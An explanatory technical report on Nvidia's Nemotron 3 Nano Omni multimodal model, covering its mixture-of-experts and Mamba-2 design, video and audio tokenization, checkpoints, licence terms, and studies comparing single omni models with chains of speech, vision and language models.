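# Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni: design, benchmark results, speed claims and early adopters

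## What Nvidia released in April 2026

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is an AI model that takes text, images, video and sound as input and answers in text. Models that take all four kinds of input are usually called omni models. Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) run much of the world's AI, released it on 28 April 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained network and run it on their own machines.

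In the launch announcement, Nvidia offers Omni as a component for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Chatting with people is not its main purpose. A larger model plans and acts, while Omni processes the screens, documents and recordings that the larger model needs to know about. Nvidia calls Omni a perception "sub-agent" in its technical blog post. In the launch announcement, Nvidia also claims nine times the throughput of other open omni models and lists seven companies that are adopting Omni and seven more that are evaluating it.

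Nvidia intends the model for businesses. The suggested uses on its page for the hosted version, *nemotron-3-nano-omni-30b-a3b-reasoning* (2026), include checking a courier's drop-off video against the delivery address, verifying drive-through orders, captioning and searching video archives, and extracting information from contracts and financial documents. They also include operating software through its graphical interface, which agents must do to handle email or browse the web.

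The model card that accompanies the download, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, limits video to two minutes and audio to one hour, and lists English as the only supported language. Users have to split longer videos or sample their frames more thinly. The audio limit is longer than any recording used in training, which ranged from half a second to 20 minutes according to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026). Users also have to convert PDF files to images, one per page. The model can produce prose, structured data in JSON format, calls to software tools, and transcripts with a time stamp for every word, but not pictures or speech.

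### Terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers. For images and sound, a separate network called an encoder produces the vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. The model then treats each patch of an image or slice of sound as a token. Omni has one encoder for images and video frames (C-RADIOv4-H) and one for audio (Parakeet), both Nvidia's own. Its context, the most it can process at once, is 256K tokens, including both the question and the answer.

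Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of them to process every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) has layers made of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters. Each MoE layer in Omni's language model has 128 experts, of which the router activates 6 per token, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on that language model. Two more experts process every token. The machine must hold every expert in memory because the router may select any of them for the next token, but it does the arithmetic only for the few that run. Omni therefore needs the memory of a model with about 30 billion parameters but roughly the arithmetic of one with 3 billion.

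The router chooses experts afresh for every token in every MoE layer, so a single query may well use most of the network over a long answer. The published design reserves no expert for sound or for documents. Descriptions of this mechanism are often wrong. Nvidia's technical blog post says the model activates the expert that each "task and modality" requires, and The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* says three billion parameters are active "per query".

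Most of the layers between the MoE layers are Mamba-2 layers, which use a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. The few others are attention layers, which store a record of every earlier token and so need more memory and computation as the input grows. Nvidia chose this mixture for the whole Nemotron 3 family to process long inputs more efficiently, as it explains in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

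BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 are number formats that store each weight in 16, 8 and about 4 bits, respectively. A smaller format makes the file smaller and usually speeds the model up, but it rounds the weights more coarsely, which can reduce accuracy.

Omni can reason by writing out a chain of thought before its answer. Reasoning is on by default, and users can turn it off by setting `enable_thinking` to false. Nvidia recommends a budget of 16,384 tokens for the reasoning alone when it is on, and a limit of 1,024 tokens for the entire output when it is off. Nvidia considers the default appropriate for text and images, but advises users to try both settings for video and audio. A benchmark score or speed measurement for Omni means little unless the tester states which setting was used.

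### The Nemotron line

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open models for agents. The third generation comes in three sizes, Nano (about 30 billion parameters), Super (120 billion) and Ultra (550 billion), according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充。1200億パラメータのSuper VL、24GBで動くBoltも* (2026). Nvidia first released Nano as a text-only model, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B, on 15 December 2025. To make Omni, Nvidia attached the two encoders to that text model and trained the combination further. Omni has a shorter context window than the text model, which Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, lists at a million tokens in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B*.

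Omni also has a predecessor in Nvidia's multimodal series, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, which had a 12-billion-parameter language model and took images and video but no audio. In the technical report, Nvidia names five changes from it:

- The Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B mixture of experts replaces the dense 12B language model.
- The model takes audio as well as text, images and video.
- It processes each image at its own proportions, where the predecessor cut images into tiles.
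- An input step called Conv3D fuses every two video frames into one, which halves the number of video tokens.
- The maximum context rises from 128K to 256K tokens.

The language model has more than twice as many parameters as the previous one, so it needs more memory, but it uses only about a quarter as many for each token.

Omni is no longer Nvidia's newest multimodal model. In a blog post of 15 October, Nvidia (2026) introduced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It handles text, images, documents and video, but Nvidia does not list audio among its inputs. ITHome's *英伟达发布 1200 亿参数大模型 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL* reports Nvidia's scores on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts, as 80.8% for the new model and 63% for Omni. On 1 December, Nvidia announced a fourth generation, whose first model is due in early 2027.

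### Why the parameter counts differ

Sources give Omni 30, 31 or 33 billion parameters, and 3 or 3.6 billion active ones. They are counting different things.

The "30B-A3B" in the name refers to the language model, which has about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Nvidia's exact count for the language model is 31.6 billion. Omni's model card truncates this to 31 billion and lists it under "total parameters", but further down attributes it to the language model alone. The encoders and projectors are additional. Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B-A3B-Reasoning-FP8*, a Hugging Face page for Dell customers, gives the model size as 33 billion, which fits the complete system. The audio encoder accounts for 0.6 billion of the difference, going by its full name, Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, and the vision encoder presumably makes up most of the rest.

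Nvidia lists the BF16 version as a 62 GB download, which is consistent with 33 billion parameters at two bytes each. The command Nvidia gives for checking the size counts a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes, and in that unit 33 billion parameters come to about 61.5 GB. Counting a gigabyte as 1 billion bytes would wrongly suggest 31 billion parameters.

Nvidia counted 3.2 billion active parameters in the text model, or 3.6 billion with the embeddings, the table that holds a vector for each text token. Artificial Analysis lists 3.6 billion, and Omni's model card lists "~3B". None of these figures includes the encoders, which add computation whenever the input contains pictures or sound. The number to use for judging whether the model fits on a given machine is 33 billion.

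### Checkpoints, hardware and availability

Nvidia released three checkpoints (saved copies of the trained network) in different number formats. The model card lists the smallest hardware that can run each one.

| Checkpoint | File size | Smallest GPU | Other hardware in the model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62 GB | one H100 (80 GB) | B200 or H200 recommended |
| FP8 | 33 GB | one L40S (48 GB) | RTX Pro 6000 or B200 recommended |
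| NVFP4 | 21 GB | one RTX 5090 (32 GB) | DGX Spark and Jetson Thor also supported |

The H100 and L40S are data-centre products. The RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card, so only the NVFP4 version of the three can run on a well-equipped home computer. DGX Spark is a small desktop machine with about 128 GB of memory, and Jetson Thor is a computer for robots and other devices.

These are minimums for running the model. The GPU also needs memory for the tokens in the context, and Nvidia's example command for a single GPU caps the context at 131,072 tokens, half of the advertised maximum. For DGX Spark, Nvidia suggests starting at the same limit and lowering it if memory runs out. Starting with version 0.20.0, the serving program vLLM could run all three checkpoints, but SGLang, a rival program, could at first run only BF16.

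The checkpoints are on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. People who do not want to run the model themselves can use it through Nvidia's own site, through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, or through cloud companies. At launch, Nvidia listed Amazon Web Services and Oracle, with Microsoft to follow, along with more than a dozen smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. Nvidia also offers the model through Dell to firms that want to run it on their own premises. Hobbyists can run it with local programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio. Nvidia also published part of the training data and code.

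### The licence

Nvidia calls the model's licence the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License in its technical blog post, but the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement under "Governing Terms" in the model card, on the FP8 page and on the page for the hosted version. The model card is the better authority because it accompanies the weights and states the terms of use, while the blog post mentions a licence only in passing. The blog's name probably carried over from the text model, which Artificial Analysis lists under the Nemotron licence.

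The answer makes little difference, because the Nemotron licence of 15 December (Nvidia, 2025) has the same terms. Apart from the title and dates, the two texts differ only in the credit line that some redistributors must include. For Omni, that line should read "Licensed by NVIDIA Corporation under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement."

Nvidia (2026) released its Open Model Agreement on 2 April. The agreement grants a free, worldwide and perpetual right to copy the model, modify it and distribute the result, including commercially. Nvidia claims no ownership of the model's output. A company that fine-tunes Omni on its own data may sell the new version under its own terms. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement, keep the existing copyright notices and, if the release came with a notice file, add the credit line. The agreement doesn't list forbidden uses, but users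 must comply with export controls and sanctions.

Two clauses deserve a lawyer's attention. Under the first, anyone who sues "any entity" on the ground that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright loses the licence on the day of filing, even though the agreement elsewhere calls the licence irrevocable. For example, a newspaper that used Omni to search its video archive would have to stop using the model if it sued another company over Omni output that copied its articles. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, has a similar clause, but it covers only patent suits and ends only the patent rights.

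The second is an indemnity, which requires users to cover Nvidia against any third-party claim arising from their use or distribution of the model or from its output. Nvidia supplies the model as is and accepts almost no liability. This will rarely matter to a hobbyist, but a business that runs customers' calls and contracts through the model takes on the legal risk of its mistakes.

All of this applies to the downloaded weights. Nvidia's free hosted trial has separate terms of service, and other hosts normally add their own terms.

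## The argument for one perception model instead of several

Developers usually chain models to let an agent process images and audio. A speech recogniser turns recordings into transcripts, a vision model turns screens and documents into descriptions, and a language model reads the text. Researchers call this chain a cascade, and they call a system end-to-end if a single model takes in the audio or images directly.

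In its launch announcement, Nvidia makes three objections to chaining separate models together. Each extra model adds delay because it has to process its input and write its output before the next one can start. Each model handles only one kind of input, so the connection between what a person said and what was on the screen at that moment can be lost. Costs and mistakes also build up along the chain. *Run Highly Efficient Multimodal Agentic AI with NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, a post on the vLLM blog by Nvidia's Nemotron team, adds that chains are complicated to coordinate and can fail in more ways. Nvidia has published no measurement of a chain to support this argument, and research on other models supports only part of it.

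### The perception sub-agent

A sub-agent is a model that does one kind of job for another model. In Nvidia's design, a planner sends Omni a screenshot, file or recording with a question, such as which button submits a form. Omni replies in text, the planner uses the reply to choose an action, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. The planner, usually the largest and most expensive model in the system, never processes the pixels or the sound. This reduces its work because a long video can take up tens of thousands of tokens and a written answer only a few hundred.

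Nvidia suggests its own Nemotron 3 Super for actions the agent performs often and Nemotron 3 Ultra for complex planning, though other companies' models can also fill these roles. Nvidia proposed this in April 2026, before Ultra was available. According to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), Ultra came out on 4 June, more than five weeks after Omni.

This design still has one hand-off, from Omni to the planner. Omni returns only text, so the planner has no access to anything on the screen that Omni leaves out. The planner can ask a follow-up question, but the first answer may not show that anything is missing.

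### A support call handled both ways

One of Nvidia's examples is a customer-support agent with a screen recording and a call recording. Suppose a customer can't export a report and says on the phone, "It works until I press this one." The planner needs to know which button causes the failure. A chain would work like this:

1. The speech recogniser transcribes the call, including the words "this one".
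2. The vision model describes the screen recording. It has no access to the call, so it may write only that the customer opened the export menu and an error appeared.
3. The language model reads both texts. If the description leaves out the click, the language model has to guess or send the vision model a narrower question.

Omni would receive the picture and sound together, with the words "this one" next to the frames that show the pointer on the button, so it could name the button in its first answer.

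Nvidia describes this ordering by time for videos that have their own soundtrack, so a company whose phone system and screen recorder produce separate files would have to synchronize them first. Omni also limits video to two minutes, so a ten-minute call would need at least five passes and another step to combine the answers, unless the company sampled fewer frames per second.

Suppose, for illustration, that the recogniser takes 2 seconds, the vision model 5 and the language model 3. Run one after another, they take 10 seconds. The recogniser and the vision model don't need each other's output, so they can run at the same time, which cuts the total to 8. If Omni takes 6 seconds, it saves 4 seconds over the sequential chain and 2 over the parallel one. The saving is largest when the language model has to call the vision model again, because repeating both steps adds 8 seconds to the chain.

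A developer can also drop the separate language model and let the planner read the transcript and the description. The planner would then have its text after 5 seconds, sooner than with Omni, and both designs would have a single hand-off. Omni's remaining advantage would be that it relates the sound to the picture before either is turned into text.

Errors compound in a chain of models. Suppose the recogniser captures the necessary detail 95% of the time, the vision model 90%, and the language model reasons correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, the chain is right in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of cases. This is too pessimistic for many real chains, because a language model can often work out the meaning of a slightly wrong transcript. The calculation also doesn't show that one model would do better, because Omni also has to process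 audio and images and reason about them, and can make errors at each of these.

### What a chain offers in return

With separate models, a developer can choose the best one for each job and replace it without changing the others. With Omni, a company that wants better speech recognition has to fine-tune the whole model, wait for a new version or add a separate recogniser. Nvidia's newer multimodal model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, has no listed audio input, so a company that moved to it from Omni would probably need a separate speech recogniser.

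A chain doesn't necessarily need more memory either. Parakeet, the recogniser that supplied Omni's audio encoder, and the language model in Omni's predecessor together have roughly 13 billion parameters, against 33 billion for Omni, so a chain of the two needs less memory if the planner reads their output directly. But the predecessor's dense language model does more arithmetic per token than Omni's.

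### Studies of speech

Most of the controlled research compares systems on speech alone. A fair comparison is hard to set up, because a chain may win only because it has a better language model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, dealt with this by using the same language model in both systems. One pair was Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and a chain of Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

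The two systems behaved almost identically when sorting news stories by topic, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared mistakes the transcription was correct, so the language model was at fault and direct access to the sound made no difference. Billa also removed the information that predicts the text from Ultravox's internal vectors, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Ultravox apparently builds something like a transcript internally. This doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its matched chain.

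Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found a clearer advantage for the end-to-end approach. They converted 1,500 Korean questions about written passages to synthetic speech and added noise at seven levels. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni, an open omni model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a chain of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size. On clean speech, the omni model scored 85.0 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and the chain scored 81.3. With the loudest noise, the omni model scored 63.0 and the chain scored 51.8.

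Transcription errors explain little of the gap on clean speech. When the researchers gave the chain's language model the original written question, it scored 81.9, still below the omni model. The two language models evidently differ in ability, perhaps because Alibaba trained the omni version further. The results under noise are better evidence for Nvidia's argument, since the chain lost about 30 points under the loudest noise, while the omni model lost 22. But small transcription errors did little harm, as the chain lost less than 2 points when about 7% of characters were wrong.

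Billa's noise test had the opposite result. With background voices as loud as the speaker, a Whisper chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. The chain used a different language model from the systems it was compared with, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of chaining. The two studies also used different languages, kinds of noise and models, so neither settles which design works better on a bad phone line.

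The length of the recording may matter more. Ugan, Züfle and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following*, entered both kinds of system in a speech-processing competition. Their chain used Parakeet and a Qwen2.5 language model, and their end-to-end system was Qwen2.5-Omni. They fine-tuned both and gave the omni model some extra rounds of training. The organisers' results, averaged across languages, were:

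| Task | Short clips: omni model | Short clips: chain | Long talks: omni model | Long talks: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate, lower is better) | 7.4% | 17.0% | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Translation (COMET score, higher is better) | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.843 |
| Question answering (BERTScore, higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.448 | 0.427 | 0.344 |

The omni model answered questions about recordings of either length better than the chain did, but it was much worse at transcribing and translating long talks. In the team's own tests, cutting the talks into segments reduced the omni model's word error rate from 37.7% to 11.7%, so length was the main problem. Cutting them also made its answers to questions much worse, because the questions often depend on the whole talk. On a surprise task that neither system had trained for, the chain scored 72% and the omni model scored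 zero.

Nvidia's model may not share these weaknesses. Ugan and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Omni had little exposure to long audio in its original training, whereas Nvidia trained its model on recordings of up to 20 minutes. If a support agent must quote a long call exactly, that ability should still be tested separately from its ability to answer questions about the call.

In the broadest comparison, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested six speech models, including Alibaba's newer Qwen3-Omni, against 12 chains and four dedicated speech translators on 16 translation benchmarks. Chains were the most reliable overall, but the newest speech models matched or beat them in various settings. End-to-end systems may help more with languages that have weak speech recognisers. The model in *Ti-Audio* (2026) translated Tibetan speech better than the chains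 it was compared with.

Direct audio should help most with tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) concludes that chains typically do well on meaning and poorly on tone and speaker identity. But a model that receives audio hasn't necessarily learned to use it. In Billa's test of recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the three open speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, while a chain scored 51.8%.

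### Studies of sound and pictures together

Nvidia's argument about lost context depends on combining different kinds of input, and there is less evidence for this. The study closest to the support call is *ScreenASR-Bench* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2,002 cases, most of them under 20 seconds, in which speech recognisers struggle with a particular word and a video frame offers a clue. For example, a map showing the word "Capitol" helps to distinguish it from "capital".

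On average, four omni models recognised 62% of the difficult words from sound alone and 77% with visual context. The gain was about 26 percentage points when the word appeared on the screen, but only 7 when a model had to infer it from the scene. A support agent would benefit most when recognising product names and error messages, which often appear on the screen.

A text description of the image worked about as well as the image itself, however. Fu and colleagues also had a separate vision model describe each frame and gave the omni models the description instead of the image. Qwen3-Omni recognised 74.9% of the difficult words with the image and 74.1% with the description, and its overall word error rate was lower with the description (4.0% against 5.5%). The results were similar for the other three omni models. Converting the image to text, the step Nvidia blames for losing context, did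 no harm here.

The test favoured descriptions because it used single frames, and the vision model that described them had earlier helped to select them for their relevance to the difficult word. In a real chain, the vision model would have to describe a whole recording with no indication of which detail matters. It would also have to run before the speech recogniser could use its description, so the chain would lose the time saved by running both at once.

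Current omni models are also not very good at relating sound to pictures. In *AVSCap* (2026), 13 models had to describe videos with sound. All scored lowest on linking the sound to the pictures, and open models often scored near zero on this even when they perceived each separately. Specialised captioning models did better than general omni models. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a method that makes a model put what it sees and hears into words before it answers. This raised scores by 5 to 7 points on two tests that require both sound and vision. Converting perceptions into text can therefore help even inside a single model.

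A chain of models can also recover lost details through follow-up questions. In *Agent-Omni* (2025), a master model sends separate questions to text, image, video and audio models, checks whether their answers are sufficient and sends more questions if they aren't. This system scored 40.0% on the video test STI-Bench, against 34.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Most of that lead probably comes from its use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, which scored 38.1% alone. Each extra round of questions also takes time.

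### The missing comparison

Nvidia's speed tests compare Omni with Qwen3-Omni and with Omni's predecessor. The company's technical blog post also cites MediaPerf, an industry benchmark of video-understanding models, on which Omni had the highest throughput in every task. Nvidia reports no result for a chain in either comparison. These results don't show that Omni is faster than a chain, because the single models it beat may also be slower than a chain. No research paper appears to have measured Omni against a chain.

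Researchers disagree about which design is generally faster. Billa says chains of models have lower delay and cost, while Papi and colleagues list extra delay and cost among the drawbacks of chains. Both studies measured output quality, not speed.

Nvidia already has the models it needs for a fair test. It could run Parakeet, the predecessor's vision model and the text-only Nemotron 3 Nano as a chain, then give Omni the same recordings on the same hardware. Omni is based on that text model, so the language models would be closely matched. The useful results would be the total time until the planner has its answer, the cost per recording and the share of correct answers.

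## How the model turns video, sound, images and text into one sequence

The language model inside Omni accepts only sequences of vectors with 2,688 numbers each. Encoders and projectors convert images and sound into these vectors. The serving software then puts all the vectors into a single sequence, and the language model runs them through the same layers. The number of vectors determines how much material fits into the 256K context (262,144 tokens) and affects how long the user waits for an answer.

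### Images

The vision encoder divides an image into patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. A step called pixel shuffle then joins each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one longer vector. The projector converts this longer vector into a token in the language model's format, so each token represents 32×32 pixels.

Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, gives a range of 1,024 to 13,312 "visual tokens" per image. These are patches counted before pixel shuffle, which reduces their number to a quarter, so the language model receives between 256 and 3,328 tokens. For square images, the range corresponds to sizes from 512×512 to 1840×1840 pixels.

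According to Nvidia's launch announcement, a computer-use agent from the company H sends Omni screenshots of 1920×1080 pixels. Each is 120 patches wide and 67.5 high. Pixel shuffle needs an even number of whole patches, so the height presumably becomes 68, which makes 8,160 patches and 2,040 tokens. A 4K screenshot of 3840×2160 pixels would need 32,400 patches, far above the maximum. It would have to be shrunk to about 64% of its width and height, making small text smaller too. An agent on a 4K screen may do better sending part of the screen at full size.

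Unlike its predecessor, Omni processes images at their original proportions. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* explains that the earlier model resized each image to fit a grid of 512×512 tiles, with at most 12 tiles in training, and added a thumbnail of the whole picture. Within that limit, the closest available shape to a widescreen image is 2:1. A 1920×1080 screenshot might become 2048×1024, which makes letters about an eighth wider relative to their height. It would also take 2,304 tokens, slightly more than it takes in Omni. Omni's images can each have a different size, and vLLM's serving code, documented in *nano nemotron vl*, keeps a separate token count for each one.

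Documents use up the context faster than screenshots because they have many pages. Nvidia's sample script for PDF files renders pages at 150 dots per inch, so a US letter page measures 1275×1650 pixels and takes about 2,080 tokens. A 100-page contract submitted in one request takes about 208,000 tokens, which fits in the full context. But on a server started with Nvidia's example limit of 131,072 tokens, only 53 pages fit if the user reserves the recommended 20,480 tokens for reasoning and the answer.

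### Sound

Omni converts every recording to a single channel with 16,000 samples per second. This preserves frequencies up to 8 kHz, enough for speech but not for the highest sounds in music. It then computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of frequencies contains, with one column every 10 milliseconds. Three layers at the start of the Parakeet encoder each halve the number of columns, together reducing it from 100 per second to 12.5, so each audio token covers 80 milliseconds. Someone who speaks 150 words per minute produces about five audio tokens per word, several times as many as a transcript of the same speech would contain.

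Some phone systems record the agent and the customer on separate channels, but Omni uses a single audio channel, so it would receive the two voices mixed. Nvidia doesn't support speaker separation, so a company with such recordings should probably submit each channel as its own file.

The software cuts audio recordings into 30-second clips of about 375 tokens each. Twenty minutes of sound takes 15,000 tokens, and an hour takes 45,000. The full context would hold 5 hours and 49 minutes of sound, but that would leave no room for a question or an answer.

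This is why Nvidia states in the technical report that the context can hold over five hours of audio. That figure describes how much audio fits, but there is no evidence that Omni can use that much. Training recordings lasted at most 20 minutes, a third of the one-hour limit in the model card. Only one stage of supervised training used a context longer than 49,152 tokens (about 65 minutes of audio), and that stage's data was documents and text, with no audio.

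### Putting sound and pictures in order

For a video with a soundtrack, Omni's software interleaves the audio and visual tokens in chronological order. At two frames per second, each second of a 512×512 video contributes 256 visual tokens and 12 or 13 audio tokens. Nvidia doesn't specify how long each run of audio or visual tokens is, so it isn't clear how close a spoken word is in the sequence to the frame it accompanies.

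The arrangement matters because the language model has no other built-in record of position. Most transformers add position information to each token. The Nemotron 3 models leave this out because their Mamba layers process tokens in order, which implicitly gives their positions, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* explains. Leaving out this information also makes it easier to extend the context beyond the lengths used in training.

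Users have to make sure the model receives a video's soundtrack. Nvidia's sample video request sets `use_audio_in_video` to false, so anyone who copies it gets an answer based only on the visuals. The standard vLLM container also lacks the audio packages, and users must install them before starting the server.

### Conv3D

Consecutive video frames are usually almost the same, so encoding each one separately wastes many tokens. Omni reduces this waste with Conv3D before the encoder's main layers and Efficient Video Sampling (EVS) after them.

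For a still image, the encoder's input layer converts each patch of 16×16 pixels into a vector. For video, Conv3D converts the patches at the same position in two consecutive frames into one vector. Nvidia calls the fused pair of frames a tubelet. The rest of the encoder and every later step therefore have half as much to process. Conv3D is part of the trained network and runs during both training and inference.

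Each tubelet contains two consecutive sampled frames, which may be far apart in the original video. When the video is sampled at one frame per second, Conv3D fuses frames taken a second apart. If the video cuts to another scene between them, the tubelet mixes two unrelated frames, and the model has to separate them.

Video frames also get much less detail than still images. Nvidia trained Omni on frames of 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 patches, chosen at random, so that users can trade resolution for more frames. Even the largest setting gives a frame only 256 tokens, an eighth of what a 1920×1080 screenshot gets. At that setting, a 1920×1080 screen recording of a support call would shrink to about 683×384 pixels. A button label 28 pixels high would shrink to 10, so the planner should ask for a screenshot if the label matters.

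### Efficient Video Sampling

EVS drops visual tokens that have barely changed since the previous tubelet. Bagrov, Khvedchenia and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Video Sampling*, introduced the method at Nvidia for ordinary frames. In Omni it works on tubelets:

1. The encoder and projector process the whole video. At 512×512 pixels, each tubelet now has 256 tokens in a grid of 16 by 16.
2. For each position in the grid, EVS compares the token with the one at the same position in the previous tubelet. It computes the cosine dissimilarity of the two vectors **a** and **b**, which is 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖). The result is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
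3. The first tubelet has no predecessor, so EVS gives all its tokens the maximum value. This guarantees that they survive.
4. EVS ranks the tokens of the entire video by dissimilarity and keeps the highest share, 1 − *q*. The user sets the pruning rate *q*. At *q* = 0.5, half of the tokens go on to the language model.

The budget applies to the whole video, so a busy passage can keep nearly all its tokens while a still one loses almost all of them. When a new slide appears in a recorded lecture, most of its tokens differ from those of the previous slide and are likely to be kept. Tokens from later frames showing the same slide are likely to be dropped, but the language model still has the slide in its context from when it first appeared.

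EVS drops a fixed share of tokens, so at *q* = 0.5 it removes half of them whether everything in the video is moving or nothing is. Bagrov and colleagues therefore suggest lower pruning rates for videos with a lot of motion and higher ones for mostly static videos. EVS may also miss slow changes, because it compares each tubelet only with the one before it. The movement of a slow progress bar could fall below the threshold at every step, although the total change is large. The method also ignores the user's question, so it may drop the detail the user asks about. Bagrov and colleagues list pruning guided by the question as future work.

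Nvidia also tested a version of EVS that compares raw pixels. It can decide what to drop before the encoder runs, which would suit a robot that must react quickly. Omni uses the version that compares encoded vectors, which Nvidia expects to cope better with sensor noise, slight camera movement and small changes in brightness. However, the encoder must then process every tubelet in full. This is one reason the delay before the first output token fell by only a third when Nvidia tested Conv3D and EVS together, although the number of tokens fell by 70%.

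For the original method, Bagrov and colleagues compared keeping the remaining tokens' original position numbers with renumbering them. This choice doesn't arise in Omni because its language model uses no position numbers, so the remaining tokens move closer together in the sequence. Information about where a token was in the frame presumably comes from the vision encoder, which adds its own positions.

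EVS is optional. Nvidia's general launch command for vLLM turns it on with a pruning rate of 0.5, but its command for the DGX Spark desktop machine omits the setting, so EVS doesn't run.

### A worked example with 512 frames

In the technical report, Nvidia counts the input tokens for a synthetic video of 512 frames at 512×512 pixels. Each frame has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, or 256 tokens after pixel shuffle. The table compares the visual token counts predicted from these figures with the totals Nvidia reports.

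| Setting | Visual tokens, calculated | Total input, reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 512 × 256 = 131,072 | about 141,000 | about 9,900 |
| Conv3D | 256 × 256 = 65,536 | about 75,000 | about 9,500 |
| Conv3D and EVS (*q* = 0.5) | 65,536 × 0.5 = 32,768 | about 42,000 | about 9,200 |

The number of visual tokens halves at each step, but another 9,000 to 10,000 tokens hardly change. Nvidia therefore reports total token reductions of 47% and 70% instead of 50% and 75%.

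Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but it most likely comes from text that the serving software inserts around the frames. The developer tomeras91 (2025) describes such text in a proposal to add EVS support for Omni's predecessor to vLLM. Each frame gets a text label with its number, followed by markers that open and close the image. If Omni's format is similar, 18 or 19 text tokens per frame would account for the difference. The labels would have to mention both frames of a tubelet, because otherwise Conv3D would have halved this text as well. A soundtrack would add far too few tokens to explain the difference, about 213, because the video lasts only 17 seconds at its 30 frames per second.

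If this is right, pruning more heavily helps less and less. At *q* = 0.9, about 6,600 visual tokens would remain, fewer than the text tokens around them.

### The layers of the language model

The complete sequence then enters the language model, which has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers and 6 attention layers, according to Nvidia's (2025) model card for the text-only Nemotron 3 Nano. The Mamba-2 and MoE layers alternate, except at six points where an attention layer sits between a Mamba-2 layer and the next MoE layer.

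Mamba-2 and attention layers carry information from one token to another. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a fixed-size memory, called the state, and updates it at each token in turn, while an attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Attention is better at retrieving an exact detail from much earlier in the input, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length, while a Mamba-2 layer's grows in proportion to the length.

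In each MoE layer, a small trained network called the router gives every expert a score between 0 and 1 based on the token's current vector, and the six highest-scoring experts process the token. By the end, a token has passed through 138 of the model's 2,944 routed experts, as well as the shared ones.

Each routed expert has about 10 million parameters, based on the dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (two matrices of 2,688 × 1,856). Together, the routed experts have about 29.4 billion of the language model's 31.6 billion parameters.

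The router receives no separate signal for the task or the type of input, so the phrase "task and modality" in Nvidia's technical blog post doesn't describe how the router chooses experts. Image vectors differ from text vectors, so some experts may have specialized in image or sound tokens during training, but Nvidia reports no measurement of this. The phrase fits the encoders better, since a request without pictures doesn't need the vision encoder and one without sound doesn't need the audio encoder.

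### Why long inputs need less memory

An attention layer keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, which consists of vectors called keys and values. A pure transformer needs this cache in every sequence layer, but Omni needs it in only six. Each of the six stores two keys and two values per token, with 128 numbers in each, for a total of 512. *nemotron 3*, a page of technical notes, does the same calculation for the larger Nemotron 3 Super, whose keys and values are the same size.

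In the FP8 and NVFP4 versions of Omni, each of these numbers takes one byte. The six attention layers need 3,072 bytes per token, or about 0.8 GB for a full context of 262,144 tokens. The 23 Mamba-2 layers need about 48 MB in total, regardless of input length. If they were attention layers of the same design, the model's total KV cache for a full context would be 3.9 GB. A server that handles many long requests at once has to hold a separate cache for each.

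Mamba-2 layers save memory only on inputs longer than 4,096 tokens. The state of one Mamba-2 layer takes about 2 MB, because Nvidia stores it at 32 bits per number, and an attention layer uses less than that on shorter inputs, such as a brief text question.

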